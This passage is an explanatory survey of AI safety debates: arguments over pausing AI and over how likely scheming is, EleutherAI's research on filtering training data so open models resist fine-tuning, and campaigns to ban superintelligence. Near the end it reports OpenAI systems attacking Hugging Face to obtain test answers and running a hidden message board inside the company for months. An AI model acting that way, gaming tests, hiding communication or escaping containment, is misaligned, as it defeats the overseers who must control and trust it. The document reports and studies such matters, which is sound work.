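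Another reader took Huebner to be disputing Yudkowsky's attitude, not his estimate of the odds. That reading fits a later interview, in 2023, in which Huebner gave a high estimate of the chance of doom. He was leading alignment at EleutherAI that year, so his pessimism did not keep him from working at an institute that published its models. His working there is not an argument for open weights, since he may have thought that models of that size made no difference to the danger, or simply that the institute was a good place to do alignment research.

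Sid Black has written much less in his own name. His name is on the GPT-NeoX-20B paper and Conjecture's self-critical retrospective, both from 2022, and he later left Conjecture. Both texts had several authors and predate the 2023 argument over a halt, so they are a poor guide to his view of one.

The two people who wrote as janus left Conjecture in late 2022, before it began to campaign for a halt. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, many of the company's interpretability researchers left after it turned to cognitive emulation. They included Lee Sharkey, the lead author of its post on sparse autoencoders. These researchers may have left because the company had dropped their subject, which is a simpler explanation than disagreement with Leahy's politics.

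The anonymous critics disliked the speculation at the end of "Simulators", where janus suggested that a model that took on the persona of a superintelligent AI would itself be superintelligent. If that is right, the same model could be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in the next, depending on which character a user called up. This view concerns where the danger lies, and includes neither an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is nor a policy.

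### Belrose's case against a pause

Belrose set out her views at far greater length in *AI pause will likely backfire*, which she wrote for an online debate in September 2023, six months after the open letter that Leahy signed. She thought the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to pause AI, because governments do not pause most new technologies.

Her first argument was that alignment research depends on feedback. Nobody gets a complicated system right at the first attempt, so engineers need to watch it fail, work out why and try again. A pause would limit alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could "already align pretty well". She did not count jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to say something harmful, as evidence against this, because people can be manipulated too, and an assistant that has been tricked may still be trying to help.

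She thought a pause would be like the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. They therefore wrote theory and argued on LessWrong, and in her view very little of it turned out to be useful. She expected that during a pause, plausible but false ideas would again become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

No such pause has happened since, so researchers have had the stronger models she wanted for them. The results are not very encouraging, as OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged in September 2026. But this doesn't show that researchers would have done better with only GPT-4 to study, and some of the failures they now worry about might never have appeared in it.

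Second, she argued that a pause could turn gradual progress into a sudden jump. She attributed almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to such jumps. When each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can use the older, well-tested one to help check the new one. After a big jump, the new model may outwit both its developers and every AI they trust.

Most proposals for a pause covered the training of models but not research on chips. Belrose assumed that the computing power a developer can buy for a given sum would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. After a pause of *t* years, the same money would therefore buy

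2^(*t*/2.5)

times as much computing power. That is 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole increase immediately. Better chips would also strengthen existing models during the pause, because a model does better when it can afford to generate many ideas and compare them.

The same formula gives an increase of only about 15% after a six-month pause, the length the open letter had asked for. The argument is therefore strong against a long pause that ends abruptly, but it hardly applies to a short one. It is also weaker against a permanent ban, or one that also restricts chips.

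Belrose's third argument was that the pause a campaigner imagines is not the one that governments would deliver. She thought an international agreement very unlikely, because any country that refused to sign, or cheated, could gain an enormous economic and military advantage. With only some countries taking part, she expected:

- secret laboratories that rent their computing power abroad
- the least cautious researchers moving to employers in countries without a pause
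- companies exploiting loopholes, for instance with models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them better
- officials vetting safety research in case it makes AI more capable, and slowing it down
- growing hostility between countries inside and outside the pause, possibly leading to war

*Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate by the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the related worry that a weakly enforced pause would mostly hold back the companies that care most about safety, because they are also the most likely to obey it.

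In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose answered a charge that she was attacking a straw man, since some campaigners wanted a national pause only as a stopgap until there was stronger international regulation. She replied that calling a pause a stopgap does not make the international agreement more likely, and that people still have to ask whether the pause would do harm if the agreement never came. That seems a fair question to ask of any plan that depends on a second step, though it also applies to her own hope that gradual progress will stay gradual.

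She later added a note to the essay saying that she would oppose even a global pause that worked. She thought a body powerful enough to enforce one everywhere would create an unacceptable risk of permanent world tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself. Leahy's allies had tried to limit this danger by giving their proposed international laboratory a broad membership. Belrose would presumably answer that the power to stop everyone else is dangerous however many countries share it.

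### Why she expects training to work

Behind all this is an optimistic view of alignment, which Belrose called the white box argument. Parents and animal trainers cannot see or adjust what happens inside a brain, and have to make do with rewards, punishments and example. Even so, most children grow up reasonably decent. AI developers can read and change every weight in a network. Training does this with gradient descent, which repeatedly replaces each weight *w* with

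*w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* measures the model's errors, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how much the errors change when *w* changes slightly, and *η* is a small step size. Everything the network computes on the way to its answer can affect the result, including any secret plan. A plan to murder people does nothing to improve the answers, so Belrose expected training to weaken it. She thought gradient descent was "almost impossible to trick".

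Gradient descent responds only to changes in the score. If a model behaves well because it is hiding a plan, the plan is helping its score, so training does not push against it. One reader of the essay suggested that training could first produce a capable planner, since planning and gathering knowledge help with many tasks, and that the planner could later work out for itself that power is useful. The reader doubted that existing interpretability tools could reliably distinguish such a model from a well-behaved one.

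Others said that training on human ratings only teaches a model to play a nicer character, without making it adopt the goals behind the behaviour. Belrose found this misleading. In her view, internalising a goal just means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so whether a model does this depends on how well networks generalise from their training. She thought language models were fairly good evidence that networks generalise well.

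### The argument from counting goals

Belrose took this further in February 2024 with Quintin Pope, another critic of the case for doom. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) was a response to a report on scheming by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. An AI schemes if it pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can later escape or gain power. Carlsmith thought some version of a counting argument lay behind most of the other reasons to expect scheming.

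A small example shows how the argument works. Suppose training could leave a model with any one of 1,000 goals. One is to help its users, and the other 999 are things like making as many paper clips as possible. Suppose also that the model can tell it is in training. A model with any of the other 999 goals would then do best by being helpful for now, because its developers would otherwise change it. All 1,000 possible models get full marks, so their scores don't reveal which goal a model has. If each goal is equally likely, the chance of getting a schemer is 99.9%.

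Belrose and Pope replied with a parody of the counting argument. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to answer those 992 correctly and the rest arbitrarily has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of those ways get almost all the other sums wrong. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else, but it learned to add.

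Bad networks can exist. Other researchers deliberately trained networks to do perfectly on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks often had weights quite similar to those of good networks. In one experiment, ordinary training avoided many such networks and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the mistake was to treat every possibility as equally likely. They pointed out that the answer then depends on how somebody divides up the possibilities. In the example above, dividing the goals into "helpful" and "anything else" would cut the chance of a schemer from 99.9% to 50%, although nothing about the model has changed. If the helpful goal is *k* times as likely as each of the other 999, the chance of a schemer is

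999 / (999 + *k*).

This is about 9% if *k* is 10,000 and 0.1% if *k* is a million. We can't estimate *k* by counting the goals, because it depends on how training works.

They also doubted that an AI has a goal in the sense the argument needs. In that argument, an AI is a general planning engine with a slot into which training puts a goal. Belrose and Pope thought that networks instead learn many habits suited to particular situations, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. They quoted Beren Millidge, a former Conjecture researcher, who argued that a fully separate slot would be inefficient because the network would have to keep information that is useless for its present task in case its goal changed. Millidge also wrote at the start of 2026 that current language models pose little threat, but that agents which keep learning after their release look significantly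 harder to align.

Even a system with an explicit target might not scheme to reach it. Belrose and Pope imagined a hospital planner that asks a language model for many treatment plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one that exploits quirks in the rating, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. That plan would be bad, but it would not involve scheming, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers.

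They put the chance that scheming would arise spontaneously in future AI at "perhaps 0.1% or less". This estimate doesn't cover other catastrophes, such as people using AI to do harm or the tyranny that Belrose feared from a global pause.

### The replies

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said that arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention. He relied more on a looser version of the argument: a model could seemingly end up scheming in lots of ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope thought the same parody defeated this version. One commenter agreed with them that the strict argument was very weak, and considered the looser one stronger but still weak evidence.

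A more damaging reply, apparently by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, appears under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He argued that critics who count properly give more weight to simpler possibilities. Real addition is far simpler than an arbitrary list of 100 million answers, so a weighted count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. Goals are different because a design that spells out "helpfulness" must use some of its information to do so, while a design that pursues whatever is in its goal slot leaves that information free. Each way of filling the slot produces another schemer that behaves well in training. After reading this, another reader cut their score for the essay from a "very grudging" +9 to +1.

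Byrnes accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, since a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie. He thought this was evidence against scheming, though possibly a tiny amount. His reply also depends on the goal slot that Belrose and Pope had rejected, so much of the dispute is over whether training produces anything like one, which neither side can settle with a counting argument.

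Another commenter objected that the parody relied on hindsight. Overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples without learning the pattern, used to be a serious problem, and engineers worked hard to avoid it. Their success does not show that people were wrong to expect it, and nobody has yet done the same work for scheming. With a sufficiently powerful AI, engineers might get only one attempt.

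A 2023 video-game experiment that came up in the same discussion supports part of each side's case. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and ignored the coin when they moved it. Putting the coin somewhere else in just a couple of per cent of training rounds fixed this. So networks do sometimes learn the wrong goal, but a little varied training can correct them without leaving some other bizarre goal in its place. However, the fix worked because the researchers could see the agent run past the coin, and a scheming AI would try to hide such behaviour.

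Belrose and Pope were right that counting possible goals proves nothing by itself, and some of their critics agreed. Their figure of 0.1% is harder to defend. Refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, and they gave only brief evidence that it is. They noted that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically once it sees a chance to escape. That is a reason to doubt scheming, but to justify 0.1% in the example above, it would have to make the helpful goal about a million times more likely than each rival. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, which is one of the abilities a schemer would need.

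People still discuss the argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, includes the condition that there be no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. People who disagree about scheming can accept the argument with that condition while disagreeing about whether training provides such a reason.

### How the views combine

The table gives the dates of each person's statements, with Leahy and Biderman for comparison. "None known" means no public statement of their own, and some of these people may well hold private views.

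| Person | Size of the risk | Open weights | A halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Racing to superintelligence is "really bad" (2025) | Helped to build EleutherAI's open data and models (2020–2022), no later view known | Wants coordination to avoid the race (2025) and tools for a slowdown (2026) |
| Sid Black | None known | Defended releasing GPT-NeoX-20B in its particular circumstances (2022) | None known |
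| Curtis Huebner | High chance of doom (2023) | None known, though he helped to run an institute that publishes models | None known |
| Nora Belrose | Spontaneous scheming perhaps 0.1% likely or less (2024) | Disagrees "pretty strongly" that open models are bad for the world (early 2023) | Opposes both national and global pauses (2023) |
| janus | None known | None known | None known |
| Connor Leahy | Expects catastrophe if development continues (2023) | Defended the weak models of 2022, fears the release of powerful ones (2023) | Wants one (2023) |
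| Stella Biderman | "A real and pressing issue" (2023) | Supports them (2023–2026) | Says nobody should develop frontier models if safety is the only goal (2026) |

Belrose's views fit together, since someone who expects training to produce well-behaved AI has less reason to fear publishing it or to stop developing it. But Biderman supports open weights without sharing that optimism. Gao's stated fear of superintelligence is close to Leahy's, but Gao has stayed at one of the companies racing to build it.

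Gao and Belrose also disagree about what coordination would achieve. Gao wishes that the developers of superintelligence could agree to hold back. Belrose thinks they probably can't, and that a world authority able to force them to hold back would be dangerous even if AI turned out to be easy to control. Better evidence about scheming might change her estimate of the risk from AI, but it would not address her objection to such an authority.

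## EleutherAI's research on making open models safer, 2025–2026

In August 2025 EleutherAI and two British partners published a method for training open models that contain little information about subjects related to biological weapons and are slow to acquire it in later training. EleutherAI had spent two years telling lawmakers that restricting open weights would do more harm than good. But it had no good answer to people who pointed out that nobody can recall a published model or stop its users from removing the safeguards. The new method was a partial answer because its protections were much harder to remove than earlier safeguards. Its lead author now worries, however, that he made it look more effective than it is.

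### Why safeguards come off

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show why open models are hard to manage. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

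A company that runs its own model can filter out dangerous questions and answers, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without those filters. Training the model to refuse is not much safer, because this suppresses dangerous knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning can bring it back. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues concluded that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this take more work.

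In an article about its *Deep Ignorance* project, EleutherAI complained that most researchers had borrowed their safety methods from companies that keep their weights private. Users could accidentally break the resulting safeguards while adapting a model to their own work. EleutherAI wanted to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because a model that has never learned how to make a bomb is little help to someone building one, even if it answers every question.

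### What the filter took out

Biderman had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and training, and Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, led the attempts to break the result. The project started from an existing collection of 24,453 scientific papers on subjects related to biological weapons. These papers are not dangerous in themselves, so the researchers could be fairly open about what they did.

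A language model went through the papers and listed about 6,000 terms typical of the unwanted subjects. A simple program then searched more than 400 million training documents and kept those containing fewer than two of the terms, about nine in ten. A second, much smaller model could classify the rest as either about those subjects or ordinary biology. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

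The researchers tried a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter skipped the second reading and removed every document with two or more terms. These made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a short final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the second reading in the final stage, where it removed 5%.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering the data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, used the same design as one of the Pythia models, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. A full training run took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than half as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. The model description in EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* lists 18 published models, one the unfiltered baseline and 17 with filtering or other safeguards. Since the filtered and unfiltered models differed only in their data,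 the researchers could attribute any gap in knowledge to the filter.

### What the models did not know

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on the background knowledge someone would need before working on a biological weapon. It has a serious flaw: always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options together and instead measured the probability the model gave each answer separately.

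On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. They nearly matched the unfiltered model on everything else the researchers tested, including academic subjects outside biology, common sense about physical objects and reading comprehension. The strong filter lowered the academic scores slightly. EleutherAI had not expected that removing so much text would weaken the models so little, and came to think that developers were more likely to filter too little than too much.

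### How much retraining the models withstood

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the same kind of papers that the exam came from. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models had learned some of it but still scored below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity is scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up. On the multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering before any tampering. Its protection collapsed after a little fine-tuning, even on nothing but Wikipedia articles, which made no difference to the filtered models.

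In the University of Oxford's announcement, Casper said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This overstates the results, because the models did improve. In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues more carefully acknowledged that 300 million tokens is a small amount, about 1/1,800 of the original training, and that anyone able to fine-tune a model briefly could continue for longer at little extra cost. They thought good material would be harder to find than computing power. The WMDP papers and questions had cost more than $200,000 to put together, and truly dangerous material might be much harder to collect.

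EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness, and hopes it is enough to stop people who have little data. A government would have plenty of data, so filtering does little about the most dangerous 1% of actors, who were the focus of Leahy's 2021 case for release. Filtering protects against the less capable people he mostly set aside, and that protection makes sense only if they can now do serious harm with a model's help.

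### Where the method fails

Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers. Without the summary in the prompt, the filtered models scored close to chance. With it, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking helped, because it also disrupts a model's use of supplied information. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.

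The researchers tried to go further by teaching the models false biology, but the results were also disappointing. They used another AI to rewrite the papers with errors, then added the altered papers to the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' exam scores, perhaps because even incorrect biology made them better at guessing.

Filtering also seems to limit what a model knows but not how it behaves. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data, and this sometimes made models easier to prompt into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, so a developer can remove them, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering will do little about a model's goals, which are the main worry of people who fear loss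 of control.

### Tests and follow-up work in 2026

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. O'Brien noted that Anthropic had got similar results with its own filter, but Casper and colleagues cited a study in which filtering had not worked for gpt-oss. They could not explain why the results differed, since companies rarely reveal how much data they remove.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested the Deep Ignorance models and argued that the models' apparent tamper resistance may come from the way they are represented rather than from missing knowledge. Their training runs were much shorter than the originals, and they limited their conclusion to those runs, but their work is still a good reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guarantee.

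A more hopeful result came from the Swiss university EPFL in November. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to push the model away from the subject as it learned. After every 50 ordinary steps of gradient descent, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that increased the model's errors on the medical documents. In simplified form, they replaced each weight *w* with

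*w* + *cη* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* covers only those documents, *η* is the usual step size and *c* sets the strength of the push. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 times |
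| 224 million parameters | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 times |
| 521 million parameters | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

Suppression only slightly reduced general knowledge. It reduced knowledge of biology more, as expected for a neighbouring subject, but far less than it reduced knowledge of medicine. The advantage grew with model size, which is also encouraging.

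The results in the column for filtering alone are less encouraging for EleutherAI. Those models caught up after about 100,000 tokens, whereas the Deep Ignorance models were still behind after 300 million. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because medicine is a much broader subject, the models were smaller and the measure was different. But the gap is too large to assume that filtering will give the same protection in another subject. Even with suppression, the largest model caught up after training on only about 0.01% as much text as it was originally trained on.

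### Filtering in a commercial model

The Chinese company Moonshot has run the most prominent commercial test of filtering so far. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of EleutherAI's models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. The company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the tasks the model practised on. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

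InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions, and still beat Moonshot's previous model. It therefore kept much of its hacking ability. Moonshot wanted to preserve the model's general programming skill, which overlaps with hacking far more than general knowledge overlaps with virology. Casper and colleagues had warned in March that nobody knew whether filtering could separate offensive hacking from defensive security work.

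Moonshot also said that it aimed not to publish weights that would make AI more capable of cyberattacks than the best existing models. Leahy described a similar limit on releases in 2022, and both limits rise as the leading closed models improve.

Other developers of open models have accepted at least part of the problem. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, had already released two open models when it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which concedes that release is irreversible. The company recommends releasing models in stages and is studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. It has since offered grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

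### O'Brien's second thoughts

By autumn 2026, O'Brien was worried that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) wrote that his paper, which emphasised what filtering could do, might have painted "a too rosy picture". He now thought it should have emphasised that filtering was not enough for a model that anyone could modify.

O'Brien particularly regretted the claim, made in a footnote, that a model would add little when a user supplied the information in the prompt, because a person who could find the information could simply read it. That was plausible for the chatbots of 2025. A year later, although he already knew how to program, he got "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock. An agent that can read a technical document and then do the work is much more useful to a criminal than a search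 engine.

In his view, a robust safeguard would stop an open model both from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. Nobody yet knows how to build one. He accused open-weight developers of neglecting this research and urged them to invest in it immediately. He did not oppose open models, which he expects safety researchers to need as AI progress speeds up.

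Readers had raised related objections when O'Brien first announced the paper. One thought that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry, and that a developer could not prevent this without weakening the reasoning that makes the model useful. Another suspected that any model so easily kept ignorant wasn't very clever. EleutherAI's experiments cannot show whether these readers were right, because its models were small and weak even for their size. O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve.

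### What the research concedes

EleutherAI now agrees with its critics that some knowledge should not be in an open model. As a precaution, it kept the documents it removed from the training data private, although publishing training data had been a large part of its case for openness.

Developers also have to filter data before training, but the European rules the institute had earlier wanted would have applied only after training, when filtering would mean training the model again from the start. Miotti's proposal to oversee training itself suits filtering better, though he made it for different reasons.

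The benefit of filtering also depends on what other developers do. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can use an equally capable unfiltered model if one is available, so by the marginal-risk method that Biderman and Skowron helped develop, a single developer's filter may change very little. Filtering would matter much more if every developer of a leading open model did it. Leahy had withheld his copy of GPT-2 for much the same reason.

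None of this research gives developers the confidence that MIRI wanted them to have before a release. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and that better attacks probably exist. Miotti had made the same point about tests for dangerous abilities.

### A system that is dangerous in itself

Some people who worry about the most advanced AI have helped with this work. Casper's co-authors on a 2026 paper included Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter, and Dan Hendrycks, one of EleutherAI's early private critics. They and their colleagues described technical safeguards as key to getting the benefits of open models while limiting the harm. The paper has more than twenty authors and deals only with technical questions, so it does not show whether Bengio or Hendrycks thinks such safeguards could make a halt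 unnecessary.

Filtering training data would not address Leahy's main fear, a superintelligence with aims of its own. Such a system would not need a virology textbook in its training data, because it could look the subject up or work it out. Filtering protects against people who want to misuse a less capable model. EleutherAI also studies deception and models' ability to recognise when they are being tested. Understanding why a model deceives people might eventually help to prevent it, but EleutherAI describes this work as the study of failures, separately from its work on safeguards. It also runs a programme on safer training for open models with the research group FAR.AI.

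Filtering might still make an uncontrolled system less dangerous for a time. One of O'Brien's readers suggested removing everything about programming and hacking from the training data, to make it harder for an AI to escape. The reader expected a superintelligence to escape anyway, but thought the filtering might give people longer to stop a weaker system. The reader saw no realistic way to get the proposal adopted, because programming is one of the main things companies sell AI to do. O'Brien was interested in a narrower version that would remove offensive hacking and keep ordinary programming. He was also examining how much training data discusses the methods researchers use to test and contain AI. He has since pointed out that future models will learn from detailed accounts of how OpenAI's system attacked Hugging Face unless developers filter them out.

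## The campaign to prohibit superintelligence, 2024–2026

In October 2024 Miotti and Leahy helped write two long texts that set out the campaign they have pursued since. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two colleagues, is a plan for governments. *The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour, Miotti and two others, explains the risk of extinction to people who know little about AI and says who is causing that risk. Less than two years later, lawmakers in London and Washington proposed bans on superintelligence, and ControlAI had drafted the British one.

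### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In the first, called Safety, countries pass laws that should stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, they set up international institutions, including a joint laboratory much like MAGIC, so that the arrangement survives rivalry and cheating. In the third, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure intelligence properly and to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

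Nobody knows exactly how far today's models are from superintelligence, so the first phase would also forbid some likely routes to it. It would bar developers from building AIs that improve other AIs, because people might then be unable to keep up with what was being built. It would also bar AIs capable of breaking out of the environment they run in, because nobody could be sure of switching them off. Before deploying a system, developers would have to justify their belief that it would stay within known limits, an idea Conjecture had already pursued in cognitive emulation. Governments would license large-scale computing to limit how generally capable AI becomes.

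Belrose had warned about this kind of long halt in 2023, because developers would suddenly have much more computing power when it ended. Licensing computing power as well as models partly addresses her objection, since developers could not use the whole increase at once. But the licences would have to outlast the halt, so the plan depends heavily on the institutions of the second phase.

### Whom *The Compendium* blames

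*The Compendium* sorts those driving the race to AGI into five groups. Utopists, who include the founders of the leading AI companies, want to build AGI to bring about the future they prefer. Big technology companies want to keep their dominance. Accelerationists think technological progress is good and that governments should not impede it. Zealots think a superior AI ought to replace humanity. Opportunists join for the money and the excitement.

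The list groups people by motive and has no separate group for open-source developers. Those who oppose regulation because they trust technology belong with the accelerationists, and a company that publishes weights to weaken its rivals belongs with big technology. Biderman, who publishes models partly because she distrusts the companies, fits neither group. EleutherAI in 2020 is also hard to place, because its founders built models partly out of fear of what larger ones would do. Knowing people's motives helps in deciding whom to argue with, but it is little help in judging whether a particular model makes catastrophe more likely.

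### How ControlAI works

ControlAI briefs lawmakers because it believes most of them have never heard of superintelligence. Between November 2024 and August 2026, it briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, as well as the British prime minister's office. It also briefs journalists and helps online creators make videos and other material about the risk from superintelligence.

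ControlAI then asks its audience to press lawmakers. Its website has tools for writing to representatives, which it says tens of thousands of people have used, and its articles include the same request. It says the thousands of messages British lawmakers have received are one reason for their support.

ControlAI reported that by August 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones supported its campaign on extinction risk. That is fewer than one in ten members of the British Parliament and about one in fifteen of the Canadian. The British supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP. Fewer lawmakers have publicly asked for a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026, a little over 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back one.

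On 8 January 2026, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, raised superintelligence in Lords questions on 26 January, the government answered that people still disagreed about what it was and whether anyone could achieve it. Three days later, Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, began her reply with AI's "transformative potential" for science, public services and economic growth.

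Leahy has also made the case in Canada, where he gave evidence to the House of Commons committee on privacy and ethics during the Parliament elected in 2025.

### The end of Conjecture

In March 2026 Leahy published a retrospective announcing that Conjecture was closing down. He was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised, to direct its US work. Buteau, in *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, summarises him as saying that the company ended after a change of product. This one-line, second-hand account does not establish how far the closure was due to money, the technology or Leahy's growing interest in policy.

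The closure also affects the case for a ban. In 2023 Miotti and his co-authors named cognitive emulation as a possible safer substitute for the AI they wanted to stop, and Conjecture was the main company trying to build it. Other researchers may take up the idea, but for now the campaign is asking countries to give up superintelligence without offering a tested alternative.

Leahy seems comfortable with banning superintelligence. The Modern CTO Podcast introduced a conversation with him, as ControlAI's US Director, by suggesting that the safest course might be to ban it outright "rather than pretend we already understand it".

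### The incidents they cite

The campaigners' main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) added that the AIs had worked together as a swarm and had built a secret message board inside OpenAI, which the company did not notice for months. OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that many of the AIs had still been in training.

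If a model can attack another company while its developer is still training or testing it, a law that applies only after release applies too late to prevent the attack. Miotti had made the same argument in 2023, when it was mostly theoretical. Bilge also pointed out that testers cannot learn much about an AI that operates computers unless they let it use a computer.

The attack did only limited damage, however, and the AIs were trying to get test answers. A leading company failed to contain its systems, which is a large part of what the campaigners claim, but this does not show that a more capable system would try to take power or that better containment could not have stopped the attack.

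Bilge used two other events from August. OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking ability, the highest risk rating in its safety rules, and paused some training for two weeks while it improved security. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings. OpenAI denied this, so the report is weaker evidence than the attack.

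Both bills followed in September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) and *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) linked them to growing fears about systems escaping human control. ControlAI's briefings had helped prepare British lawmakers, but OpenAI's troubles probably explain much of the timing. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

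### The bills in London and Washington

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had first proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to create a narrower power, a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. Writing for PoliticsHome, he encouraged the House of Lords to take this up, but said a kill switch would have limits when used against systems more capable than the people responsible for security.

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He told MPs that a superintelligence in a British data centre would be like "a rogue power", under nobody's command. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their own bill on 23 September.

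The table compares the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI drafted for Britain, with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the American bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar.

| | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Also AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
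| Limits on lesser systems | Precautions against improving four dangerous skills, and a ban on automating AI research | A pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules |
| Prison | Up to life | Up to 20 years |
| Penalty for companies | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | The "corporate death penalty" |
| Other countries | The government must seek a worldwide ban | The government must pursue international agreements and use tools such as export controls |

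The "corporate death penalty" usually means that a government dissolves a company. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Supporters in Britain also make nuclear comparisons. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence research institute, a former defence secretary called the threat from superintelligence similar in scale to that of nuclear war.

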